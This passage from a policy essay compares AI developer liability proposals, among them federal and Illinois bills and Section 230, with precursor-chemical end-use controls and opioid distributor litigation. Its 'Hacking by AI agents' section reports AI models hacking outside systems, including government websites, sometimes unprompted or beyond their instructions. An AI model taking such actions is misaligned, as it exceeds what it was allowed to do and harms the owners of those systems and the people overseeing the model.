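The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) comes close to Ng's position. It recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This protection would have no conditions, so developers would not have to publish anything or check any deployer to qualify. States could still enforce their general laws against developers, including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The White House argues that AI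 development crosses state borders and affects national security, and that a patchwork of state rules would make the country less competitive.

These provisions conflict in the phone-agent case. A negligence suit by the victims would rest on general state law, which the framework preserves, but it would also arise from a third party's crime. "Penalize" might cover only fines and other punishments, and not claims for compensation. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the proposal "something like a liability shield" that stops short of full immunity and has no precise limits.

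Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, expects further disputes over what counts as a third party's conduct. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, and a company without them breaks the law whatever its users do. A duty to keep monitoring a model and adapt its safeguards is easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that the state is really punishing it for what users did. Tran thinks states may therefore write narrower laws.

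The ban would clearly cover a state law that made a developer pay whenever a deployer's customer committed fraud. A law that fined developers for failing to ask deployers about their customers, whether or not anyone came to harm, would instead punish the developer's own omission. But the framework also says that states should not regulate AI development, and a developer could argue that such a law does so.

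The White House would keep general state laws and override many of those written for AI. The gun Act does almost the opposite, since its predicate exception favours statutes about gun sales over general negligence law. New York used a special statute to allow lawsuits against gun companies despite the Act's shield, but a state could not reliably do the same for AI developers under the White House proposal. Gun companies also need federal licences, whereas AI developers would not. The White House asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

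The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, which the White House wanted by the end of 2026. Proskauer doubts that such sweeping preemption (federal law overriding state law) can pass. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill two days before the framework. It shares much of the framework's direction but differs on liability and would give private parties a limited right to sue.

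Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The following month, the pair introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits would supply some of the supervision that the White House framework lacks, but they concern the most severe risks, so they would do little about fraud by a deployer's customers.

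### Section 230

Commentators often compare these proposals with Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Like the White House proposal, it shields a company from liability for its users' wrongdoing without requiring a licence or precautions in return. Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

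Section 230 protects a service only against claims over content that someone else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider. The model partly composes a phone agent's lies, so its developer might not be protected. Tran reported in April 2026 that no company had seriously relied on the law in a case about AI-generated text. OpenAI could have done so when a radio host sued it over a false story from ChatGPT, but it won on ordinary defamation law. Under the White House proposal, a developer's protection would depend on who broke the law, regardless of who composed the words.

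### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

OpenAI backed a different kind of shield in Illinois, Senate Bill 3444, which Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* treats this support as a change of strategy for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills, and reports that critics find the bill unusually permissive.

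The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone creates or uses with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

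To gain protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and must publish a report on its risk assessments at release. It can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. It loses the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

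These conditions require developers to do very little about deployers. The protocol has to summarise the developer's tests, its danger thresholds, its safeguards and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm, but only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer". The bill does not require a developer to find out who its deployers are or what their customers do. The developer also writes its own protocol, and the bill sets no minimum safety standard for it to meet.

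The shield would not cover the phone-agent case, because the loss was only $20 million and people directed the fraud. A developer could therefore be liable for carelessly enabling that fraud but immune if the same carelessness helped someone kill 200 people in a chemical attack. A supporter could answer, as supporters of the gun Act did, that only enormous claims threaten to destroy a company. But developers have more control over whether a model will help with a chemical weapon than over how thousands of businesses use its voice, so it is strange to excuse carelessness about chemical weapons.

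Unlike the gun Act, the bill makes a general exception for recklessness, which helps victims. However, it has no exception for negligent entrustment, and no predicate exception for a developer that knowingly breaks another statute. A developer would lose the shield if it failed to follow its own protocol before release, but it sets the protocol's terms itself and no official has to approve them. The bill also creates no licensing system.

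The Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day its latest deadline expired. Illinois instead enacted Senate Bill 315, which imposes duties on developers without giving them immunity. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the law requires yearly outside audits from 2028. Only state officials can enforce the law, so it gives victims no new right to sue.

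### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve their clients. If an AI error in that work harmed a client, the client could not sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The client could still sue the professional for malpractice, so in practice much of the liability would move to the person who chose to rely on the product.

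The developer would have to publish the model's specification and a model card, a technical document covering matters such as the model's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. It could black out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each deletion in writing. The bill's findings justify this exchange on the grounds that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and that professionals cannot meet their existing duty to understand their tools if developers conceal how the tools work.

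A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. It would also lose protection for harm caused by its failure to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. This update rule is closer to the gun Act's predicate exception than anything in SB 3444, because the supplier loses its immunity through its own breach of a statutory duty, and only for harm the breach caused. A breach is easier to prove, though, because the client would not have to show that the developer knowingly broke the law. The bill also leaves state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation in place.

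The licensing behind this shield applies to the user. Doctors and lawyers need licences, owe duties to their clients and can lose the right to practise, so it is more reasonable to let the developer rely on them, much as a raw-material supplier may rely on an expert buyer. A firm that signs up for a phone agent with a payment card offers no such assurance. The bill would not help the developer in the phone-agent case anyway, because it concerns honest mistakes in professional work and does not cover claims over conduct outside that work.

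The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has gone by.

### The administration's turn to existing law

By the autumn of 2026, leading supporters of light regulation were defending developer liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

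This does not necessarily contradict the March framework. A developer could be liable for what its model does by itself and still be exempt when a deployer's customer uses the model to commit a crime. But under Bessent's formula it is unclear which case covers a fraudulent phone call, since the developer's model generates every word of it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough and find few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, told reporters that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it and leave nobody liable.

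### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed of the opposing bills, the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill therefore covers foreseeable misuse by deployers and their customers, as well as harm from the model's own behavior.

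The bill would remove one of the main obstacles for the phone-fraud victims because it counts financial injury as harm. They would still have to prove that something was wrong with the product. To claim careless design, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. They might propose a model that refuses to speak as a bank unless the deployer has confirmed that its customer is a bank. The bill does not specify whether a strict liability claim requires the same proof, so courts would have to decide.

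The developer's most obvious failure in that case was not requiring the deployer to check its customers, and the bill covers this poorly. It defines design by the product's characteristics and by how the developer trained, tested and adjusted it. A requirement to check customers is a condition of supply, so it does not fit easily into that definition. The victims might therefore do better under state negligence law, which the bill leaves in force except where the two conflict.

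Under the bill, a deployer that licenses an AI system is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If the deployer was only careless, and the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case on request. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer can be held liable in its place. However, the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or produces an AI system, which probably includes a company that builds a phone service on someone else's model. That company could then be liable as the developer of the phone service, alongside the developer of the model.

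The bill would also expose companies that publish open weights to liability. They would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but this exemption would not cover changes they could reasonably have anticipated, such as the removal of safeguards. Developers also could not use contracts with deployers to escape liability under the bill, because it would make such terms unenforceable.

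The sponsors say in their findings that unpredictable liability endangers the public and small businesses, and that product liability law would give developers certainty and a reason to make their systems safe. The head of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies* that victims should be able to go before a jury as they can "with any other product". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill was still with the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*.

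States have similar proposals. Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) the day after Cunningham filed his shield bill there. Her bill would allow product liability suits against developers and hold deployers liable for substantial changes or intentional misuse. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for states that would add joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one responsible company in the chain. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

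### Hacking by AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that when a recklessly made product shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that state tort law could already provide some accountability, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard suited to human defendants. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

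Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill carries both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that someone who operates an agent is liable if they know that it will recklessly cause hacking damage, while a developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

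On this account, the developer's liability depends on the agent's abilities and safeguards, not on who gave the order. The developer could be liable both for an agent that broke into a hospital's computers unprompted and for one that a deployer's customer deliberately sent to do so. Many advanced models can write software and find flaws in it, so their developers could seldom deny knowing that the models might be used for hacking. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in negligence law, but prosecutors could also bring charges. The bill would not cover the phone fraud, because the fraudsters deceived people rather than breaking into computers.

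### The CLAIM Act

Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft with Obernolte, released her own draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their AI agents. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. That would help third parties most when a fraudster has fooled a careful deployer with forged documents.

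Whether the draft would help the phone-fraud victims depends on when the law attributes harm to the agent. If an agent's lies count as its own conduct even when a fraudster ordered them, the developer would pay for nearly every such fraud. If the draft covers only agents that go beyond their instructions, the victims would be no better off. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for developers has the same problem.

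### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. Rozen (2026) first reported the terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

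This duty has the same name as the one in negligence law but would work differently. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. This would let officials supervise developers before any harm occurs, but it would not by itself compensate anyone. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach and whether the override would extend to state negligence law. If it did, victims could have fewer claims than they have now, despite the new federal duty of care.

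The draft would cover some misuse by deployers and their customers. Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, and someone would usually have to use the model deliberately to create one. The draft would not cover ordinary fraud, however many people lost money. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported in September that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely to lead to action in 2026. Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless a sponsor reintroduces it.

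## The case for end-use controls, from the law on precursor chemicals

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose but is also a starting material for methamphetamine. Its sellers want customers with colds but cannot always tell them from methamphetamine makers. End-use controls require sellers to check their buyers before anyone is harmed. Unlike the gun Act, these controls do not protect sellers from lawsuits over their customers' crimes.

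The main argument for end-use controls is that the sale is the easiest place to intervene. A trafficker hides the laboratory, and police may never find it, but the seller is a company that has an address, keeps invoices and knows what a normal order looks like. Asking a buyer a few questions takes little effort, and an honest buyer can usually answer them. Officials who collect reports from many sellers may also notice a buyer who splits purchases among them, which no single seller could see. The rules also set out in advance what a seller must do, which a general duty of care does not.

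### Listing chemicals by risk

The United Nations (1988) set out the basic scheme in Article 12 of its convention against drug trafficking, which 191 states and the European Union have joined. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, assesses each candidate chemical. It must find that traffickers frequently use the chemical to make illegal drugs and that the resulting harm is serious enough to justify international action. It must also consider how important the chemical's lawful uses are and how easily lawful users and traffickers could switch to alternatives. A commission of governments then decides by a two-thirds majority whether to list the chemical. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

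This test depends on what traffickers already do. A chemical that people could use to make drugs, but rarely have, does not qualify. The test spares lawful trade from controls based on speculation, but a new method usually has to become common before the chemical it uses goes on the list.

Countries regulate more dangerous chemicals more strictly. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022) describes two lists in American law. List I contains chemicals, such as ephedrine, that are important to making an illegal drug. List II contains other chemicals that drug makers use, such as the solvent acetone. The lists began with 20 chemicals in the late 1980s and had grown to 47 by 2022. Britain has four categories, and the duties on businesses depend on the category.

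A general-purpose AI model is more like acetone than ephedrine, since nearly every industry can use it and misuse is a tiny share of total use. The chemical rules impose their lighter set of duties on such products.

### Registration, identity and intended use

American companies that make, distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration every year, usually with a separate registration for each site. Before approving a new applicant, the agency inspects the applicant's premises, asks for lists of its suppliers and customers, and reviews how it identifies suspicious orders. The agency also considers the applicant's experience, criminal record and controls against diversion, the movement of a chemical from lawful trade into illegal use. It can suspend or revoke a registration. Companies that handle only List II chemicals do not have to register,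 but they must keep records and file reports.

The seller must then identify each buyer, and the U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* requires the buyer to present proof of identity. Under the agency's manual, an individual or a customer paying cash must provide a signature, a driving licence and one other form of identification. For a company, the seller must check that it exists, for example through a credit bureau or chamber of commerce, and that the person ordering is authorised to buy for it. The manual describes the purpose as knowing what each customer normally buys, so that the seller can spot an abnormal order.

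These American rules focus on who the buyer is and how it behaves. British rules also cover what the buyer intends to do with the chemical. The Home Office's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) says that sellers of the most tightly controlled chemicals must get a declaration from the end user showing the specific intended use. These sellers must also hold a licence and appoint a responsible officer for the trade. Breaking these rules, or knowingly or recklessly giving false information, is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

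A declaration is useful even if a trafficker lies in it. Prosecutors can prove the lie more easily than drug manufacture, and the seller can check later orders against the stated purpose and notice, for example, when a small perfume maker orders enough of a chemical to supply a factory.

The European Union applies similar rules to ingredients for home-made explosives under Regulation 2019/1148. Shops may not sell concentrated hydrogen peroxide and certain other chemicals to the public unless a national authority has licensed the buyer. Business customers must prove their identity and state their trade and how they intend to use the chemical. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

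In some cases, the rules also make a supplier check the business that sells its product to the public. American shops that sell cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine must keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and record most sales in a logbook. Each customer may buy no more than 3.6 grams a day. Before selling any, the shop must certify to the government that it has trained its staff, understands the rules and agrees to follow them. The government publishes a list of certified shops, and a 2010 law made it illegal to supply these medicines to any shop not on it.

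This arrangement closely matches the chain from developer to deployer to user. The wholesaler must confirm that the shop has formally accepted the duty to check its customers, but doesn't have to check them itself. An equivalent rule in the phone-agent case would have stopped the developer from supplying the deployer until the deployer certified that it screened the firms that signed up. However, the shop certifies itself, so the wholesaler could comply fully while supplying a shop that lied.

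### Records, reports and refusals

For many listed chemicals, a seller's duties under American law begin above a set quantity, which spares small buyers and their suppliers most of the paperwork. To stop traffickers from staying below the threshold by placing many small orders, the seller must add up each customer's purchases over the calendar month. A seller with several branches must also have a system to detect customers who split purchases among them to avoid the threshold. Sellers must keep a record of each regulated sale for two years, including the date, quantity, parties and method of delivery.

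The seller must also report any regulated sale that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or another circumstance the seller believes may point to illegal use. It should telephone the agency as early as possible, preferably before completing the sale, and send a written report within 15 days. Article 12 also calls for manufacturers, traders and retailers to report suspicious orders to the authorities.

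Reporting an order is different from refusing it. The American statute expressly forbids selling to a buyer who matches a description the government has already given the seller, unless officials approve the sale. It has no similar ban on filling an order that merely looks odd. Still, a seller that reports an order as suspicious and then fills it takes a serious risk, because the report is evidence that it knew something was wrong.

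A country can also ask to be notified before anyone ships it a chemical in the first of the convention's two tables. The exporting government must then tell it who is sending and receiving the chemical, how much is coming, and where and when it should arrive. Its officials can use this information to check whether the buyer exists and has any use for the chemical. The U.S. Code's *Notification, suspension of shipment, and penalties with respect to importation and exportation* requires traders to notify the American government at least 15 days before importing or exporting a listed chemical, with exceptions for regular customers and importers. Under the agency's definitions, a broker or other intermediary cannot count as a regular customer.

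### How much a seller must know to be guilty

Failing to keep a record is a regulatory offence. Supplying chemicals to an illegal drug maker is much more serious, and the seller's guilt depends on what it knew. Legal systems use different tests for that knowledge.

In the United Kingdom, a person commits a crime by supplying a listed precursor if they "knew or suspected" that it was for making illegal drugs. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money laundering case, the English Court of Appeal said that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. But the test concerns what the seller actually thought, so a seller to whom the possibility never occurred is not guilty of this offence, however obvious the signs were.

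The American test is harder on inattentive sellers. Section 841(c)(2) of title 21 makes it a crime to distribute a listed chemical "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. *Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that the seller must have known facts that would lead a reasonable person to that conclusion. The seller need not have drawn the conclusion or known that the chemical was listed.

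The court held in *United States v. Munguia* (2012) that a jury must also consider the defendant's knowledge and sophistication. An experienced chemical distributor may therefore be guilty on facts that would not make a teenage shop assistant suspicious. By the same reasoning, a large AI developer with its own abuse investigation team would have less excuse for missing a pattern of misuse than a two-person start-up.

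Export controls apply a third test to goods that are on no list. In an article on AI and export rules, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes American "catch-all" controls dating from the early 1990s. They require a licence to export any product, software or technology subject to the rules if the exporter knows it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" of such use, and an exporter that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them.

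Official guidance also tells exporters to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances in an order, and to resolve any doubts before shipping. If an exporter does not suspect anything, the government can inform it that a transaction may involve a forbidden use. The exporter then needs a licence even if it would not otherwise have needed one. CSET points out that these powers already apply to AI models. They do not cover transactions wholly within the United States that involve no foreign person, and they would not cover fraud by telephone.

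As with negligent entrustment, none of these tests makes a seller guilty merely because it knows that some customers are criminals. In the phone-agent case, 99.6 per cent of customers were honest, so knowing that some were not falls far short of knowing that misuse was highly probable. The tests begin to matter when the seller has information about a particular customer, such as a series of complaints. The British test would then be the easiest to meet if an employee had written "this looks like a scam" in an internal message. The American test might apply to a company whose staff had read the complaints without thinking about them.

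### What compliance does not protect against

A seller that follows every step can still face prosecution. The Drug Enforcement Administration warns that a customer's registration neither confirms that its business practices are proper nor relieves the seller of its duty to evaluate each transaction. A seller with a complete file on a registered buyer could therefore be guilty if the buyer's orders gave it reasonable cause to believe the chemical was going to a drug laboratory.

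Complying with the lists is not a complete defence either. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts C* makes it a crime to possess any chemical or equipment, listed or not, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. A 1996 law also lets the government fine a company that supplies certain laboratory goods to an illegal drug maker with reckless disregard for how the buyer will use them. The maximum fine was originally $250,000.

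The precursor statute protects a shop that releases its logbook to the police in good faith, but it gives sellers no general protection from private lawsuits over bad sales, even if they keep good records. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, not conclusive proof. A careful seller also loses business whenever a suspicious customer finds a competitor that asks fewer questions.

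If a completed form guaranteed immunity, sellers would have little reason to look beyond it, and traffickers would learn to fill it in correctly. But without that guarantee, sellers lose some of the certainty that detailed rules are meant to provide. A company knows exactly which records to keep, but whether an order gives "reasonable cause to believe" is nearly as open to argument as whether a company took reasonable care.

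### Replacements for listed chemicals

Traffickers have repeatedly avoided the lists by changing what they buy. When a 1988 American law controlled bulk ephedrine, they turned to ephedrine tablets and capsules, which it did not cover. Congress regulated those in 1993, and traffickers switched to pseudoephedrine. Congress tightened the rules on pseudoephedrine in 1996 and 2000 but left gaps for tablets in blister packs. Illegal drug makers began to buy cold medicines from ordinary shops, and the restrictions on shops followed.

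The newest substitutes exist only because of the controls. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors* (2025) defines a "designer precursor" as a close chemical relative of a controlled substance, made to get round the rules. It usually has no recognised lawful use. The Board also describes "masked" precursors, which chemists have altered so that the buyer can easily turn them back into the controlled chemical. In the year to November 2024, governments told the Board of more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, fewer than 15 per cent of which were under international control.

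National laws can lag further behind. The UN commission listed 4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor, in 2024, but Britain's domestic controls did not cover it until June 2026. British businesses already had to keep records and report suspicious orders for 13 other chemicals, but ignoring some of those duties was not a crime until the same date.

One response is to list whole families of chemicals. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) shows that governments listed 16 related amphetamine and ecstasy precursors together in 2024, instead of waiting for traffickers to adopt them one by one. The Board also keeps a surveillance list of chemicals that drug makers are known to use but that are not under international control. Its broad definitions cover common derivatives, and it includes recommended steps for governments and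 companies.

The Board's surveillance list is voluntary, and so is an online system it launched in 2022 for notices about uncontrolled chemicals. By July 2025, 80 countries and territories were using it and had sent 2,400 notices. The equivalent system for controlled chemicals handles 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year. Voluntary methods let officials act quickly on a new chemical, but a dishonest seller can ignore them.

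Canada has put more weight on the circumstances of the sale. RRI Canada's *Keeping Precursors Out of the Wrong Hands*, a summary of the country's new regulations, explains that when licensed and registered dealers reasonably suspect that a transaction may lead to illegal drug production, they must report it within 72 hours of forming that suspicion. Reporting was previously voluntary. Dealers must explain their suspicion, and the regulations protect them from civil liability for reporting. The health minister can also change the conditions of a licence at any time. A dealer may therefore have to respond to a new method of trafficking before the law names it, but only if it involves precursors that the regulations cover.

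According to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, companies in the European Union currently have no legally binding duties for chemicals outside the official schedules. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that listing substances individually has run into difficulties as drug markets have changed. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader change, a single regulation that would set special rules for designer precursors and simplify the controls on ordinary trade. The Commission expects the simpler controls to save companies and authorities €25.27 million a year. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in June 2026.

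Designer precursors are easier to regulate than most dual-use goods because a near-total ban barely affects legitimate industry. Officials can require the few researchers who need them to get a special licence. This approach would not work for acetone or a general-purpose AI model, because both have many legitimate uses.

### Whether the controls reduce harm

The Drug Enforcement Administration credits the 1988 American law with reducing the supply of methamphetamine, citing a fall in the number of laboratories seized over the next three years. This is weak evidence, because seizures could also have fallen if police were looking less hard or the laboratories had moved.

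A better test came in 1995, when the government shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used data from California to compare the market before and after the sudden shutdown. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially.

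The market price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment and arrests were close to their previous levels within 18 months. Supporters of precursor controls can fairly say that the disruption kept many people out of hospital while it lasted. But the study measured the effect of closing two companies that supplied a large part of the market, not of making hundreds of companies check identification. It is therefore better evidence about the value of finding the worst suppliers than about the value of routine paperwork.

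*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) examines a more ordinary measure. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines, mostly by limiting quantities, putting the products behind the counter and checking identification. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had adopted the rules with changes in states that had not yet done so. This difference-in-differences design helps to separate the effect of the rules from national trends.

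The researchers estimated that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Most of these were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent. They found no evidence that the drug's quality-adjusted price rose, and no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients. Drug arrests did not change either. They attribute this to users switching to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico increased at about the same time.

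The fall in the number of laboratories was still a benefit, because making methamphetamine produces toxic waste and can endanger people nearby. The consumption figures are imperfect, since the researchers had to rely on drug tests and the workplace data ended in April 2006. Even so, the two studies suggest that controls on one group of suppliers can change where a harmful product comes from without reducing how much people use. Similarly, a fraudster whom one AI developer turns away might go to another or download an open-weight model.

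According to the 2013 study, methamphetamine was a promising target for controls because making ephedrine and pseudoephedrine requires a complex industrial process, so only a small number of factories do it. Controls are more likely to work where buyers depend on a few suppliers and cannot make the product themselves. These conditions fit the most advanced hosted models better than they fit smaller models that anyone can run.

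Recent results from the international notice system are more encouraging. Mishra reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal* that authorities used the system in March 2025 to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. The Board estimated that traffickers could have made between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses from the shipment. The UN commission had placed the chemical under international control only the year before, so keeping the list up to date made a practical difference.

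A seizure is not a measure of how much fentanyl use it prevented, since the traffickers may have found another shipment. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), a University of Virginia study, supports that concern. It examined shipments to Mexico of chemicals linked to illegal drugs between January 2020 and April 2026, and found that the overall volume remained broadly stable while the routes, companies and types of chemical changed dramatically. The figures cover recorded trade, much of which may be lawful, and exclude smuggling.

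Officials have struggled to estimate the effects of further controls. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) predicted that its proposal would reduce the availability of precursors to drug makers by 60 per cent. The Commission's review board asked the Commission to explain that figure in detail. It also questioned whether anyone could judge the burden on industry proportionate when the benefits for health and crime reduction were so unclear. The Commission responded by stating the estimate's limitations more prominently.

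### The lawsuits against opioid distributors

Precursor controls do not compensate people harmed by drugs. But a supplier's regulatory duties can help victims bring tort claims, as happened with US distributors of prescription opioids.

Drug distributors buy painkillers from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. Federal regulations from the 1970s required them to run a system for detecting suspicious orders, including orders of unusual size or frequency, and to report those orders to the government. In 2018, Congress put the duty into a statute, *Suspicious orders*, which requires each registered company to "design and operate a system to identify suspicious orders". In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the government's decision to revoke the registration of a distributor that had failed to report such orders. The court accepted that a distributor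 must either hold a suspicious order or investigate it and resolve the suspicion before shipping.

One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years. That is more than 11,000 pills a year for each resident, although many of the customers came from elsewhere.

The federal drug laws did not give cities or counties a right to sue distributors for breaking these rules, so thousands of local governments and many states sued under other laws, mainly for public nuisance and negligence. They used the federal duties to show how a responsible distributor should have behaved. In 2019, the federal judge in Ohio managing most of the cases ruled that the distributors had a duty to identify and report suspicious orders, and not to ship them without first investigating.

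The local governments had advantages that Mexico lacked in its case against the gun makers. No liability shield protected the distributors. The law required them to look for suspicious customers, so they could not argue that policing pharmacies was not their responsibility. And because they had to report their opioid sales, a federal database showed how many pills each company had sent to each pharmacy, while Mexico's complaint did not have that kind of detail.

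In 2022, the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, completed a settlement to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement's size shows that the companies took the claims seriously, but not that they would have lost.

Courts have reached different conclusions in the cases that did go to trial. Later in 2022, a federal judge in West Virginia ruled against the city of Huntington and the surrounding county. He held that the state's nuisance law did not cover opioid sales, and that the distributors had not acted unreasonably in filling orders based on doctors' prescriptions. A federal appeals court revived the case in October 2025. Ohio's highest court held in 2024 that a product liability statute barred public nuisance claims of this kind, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

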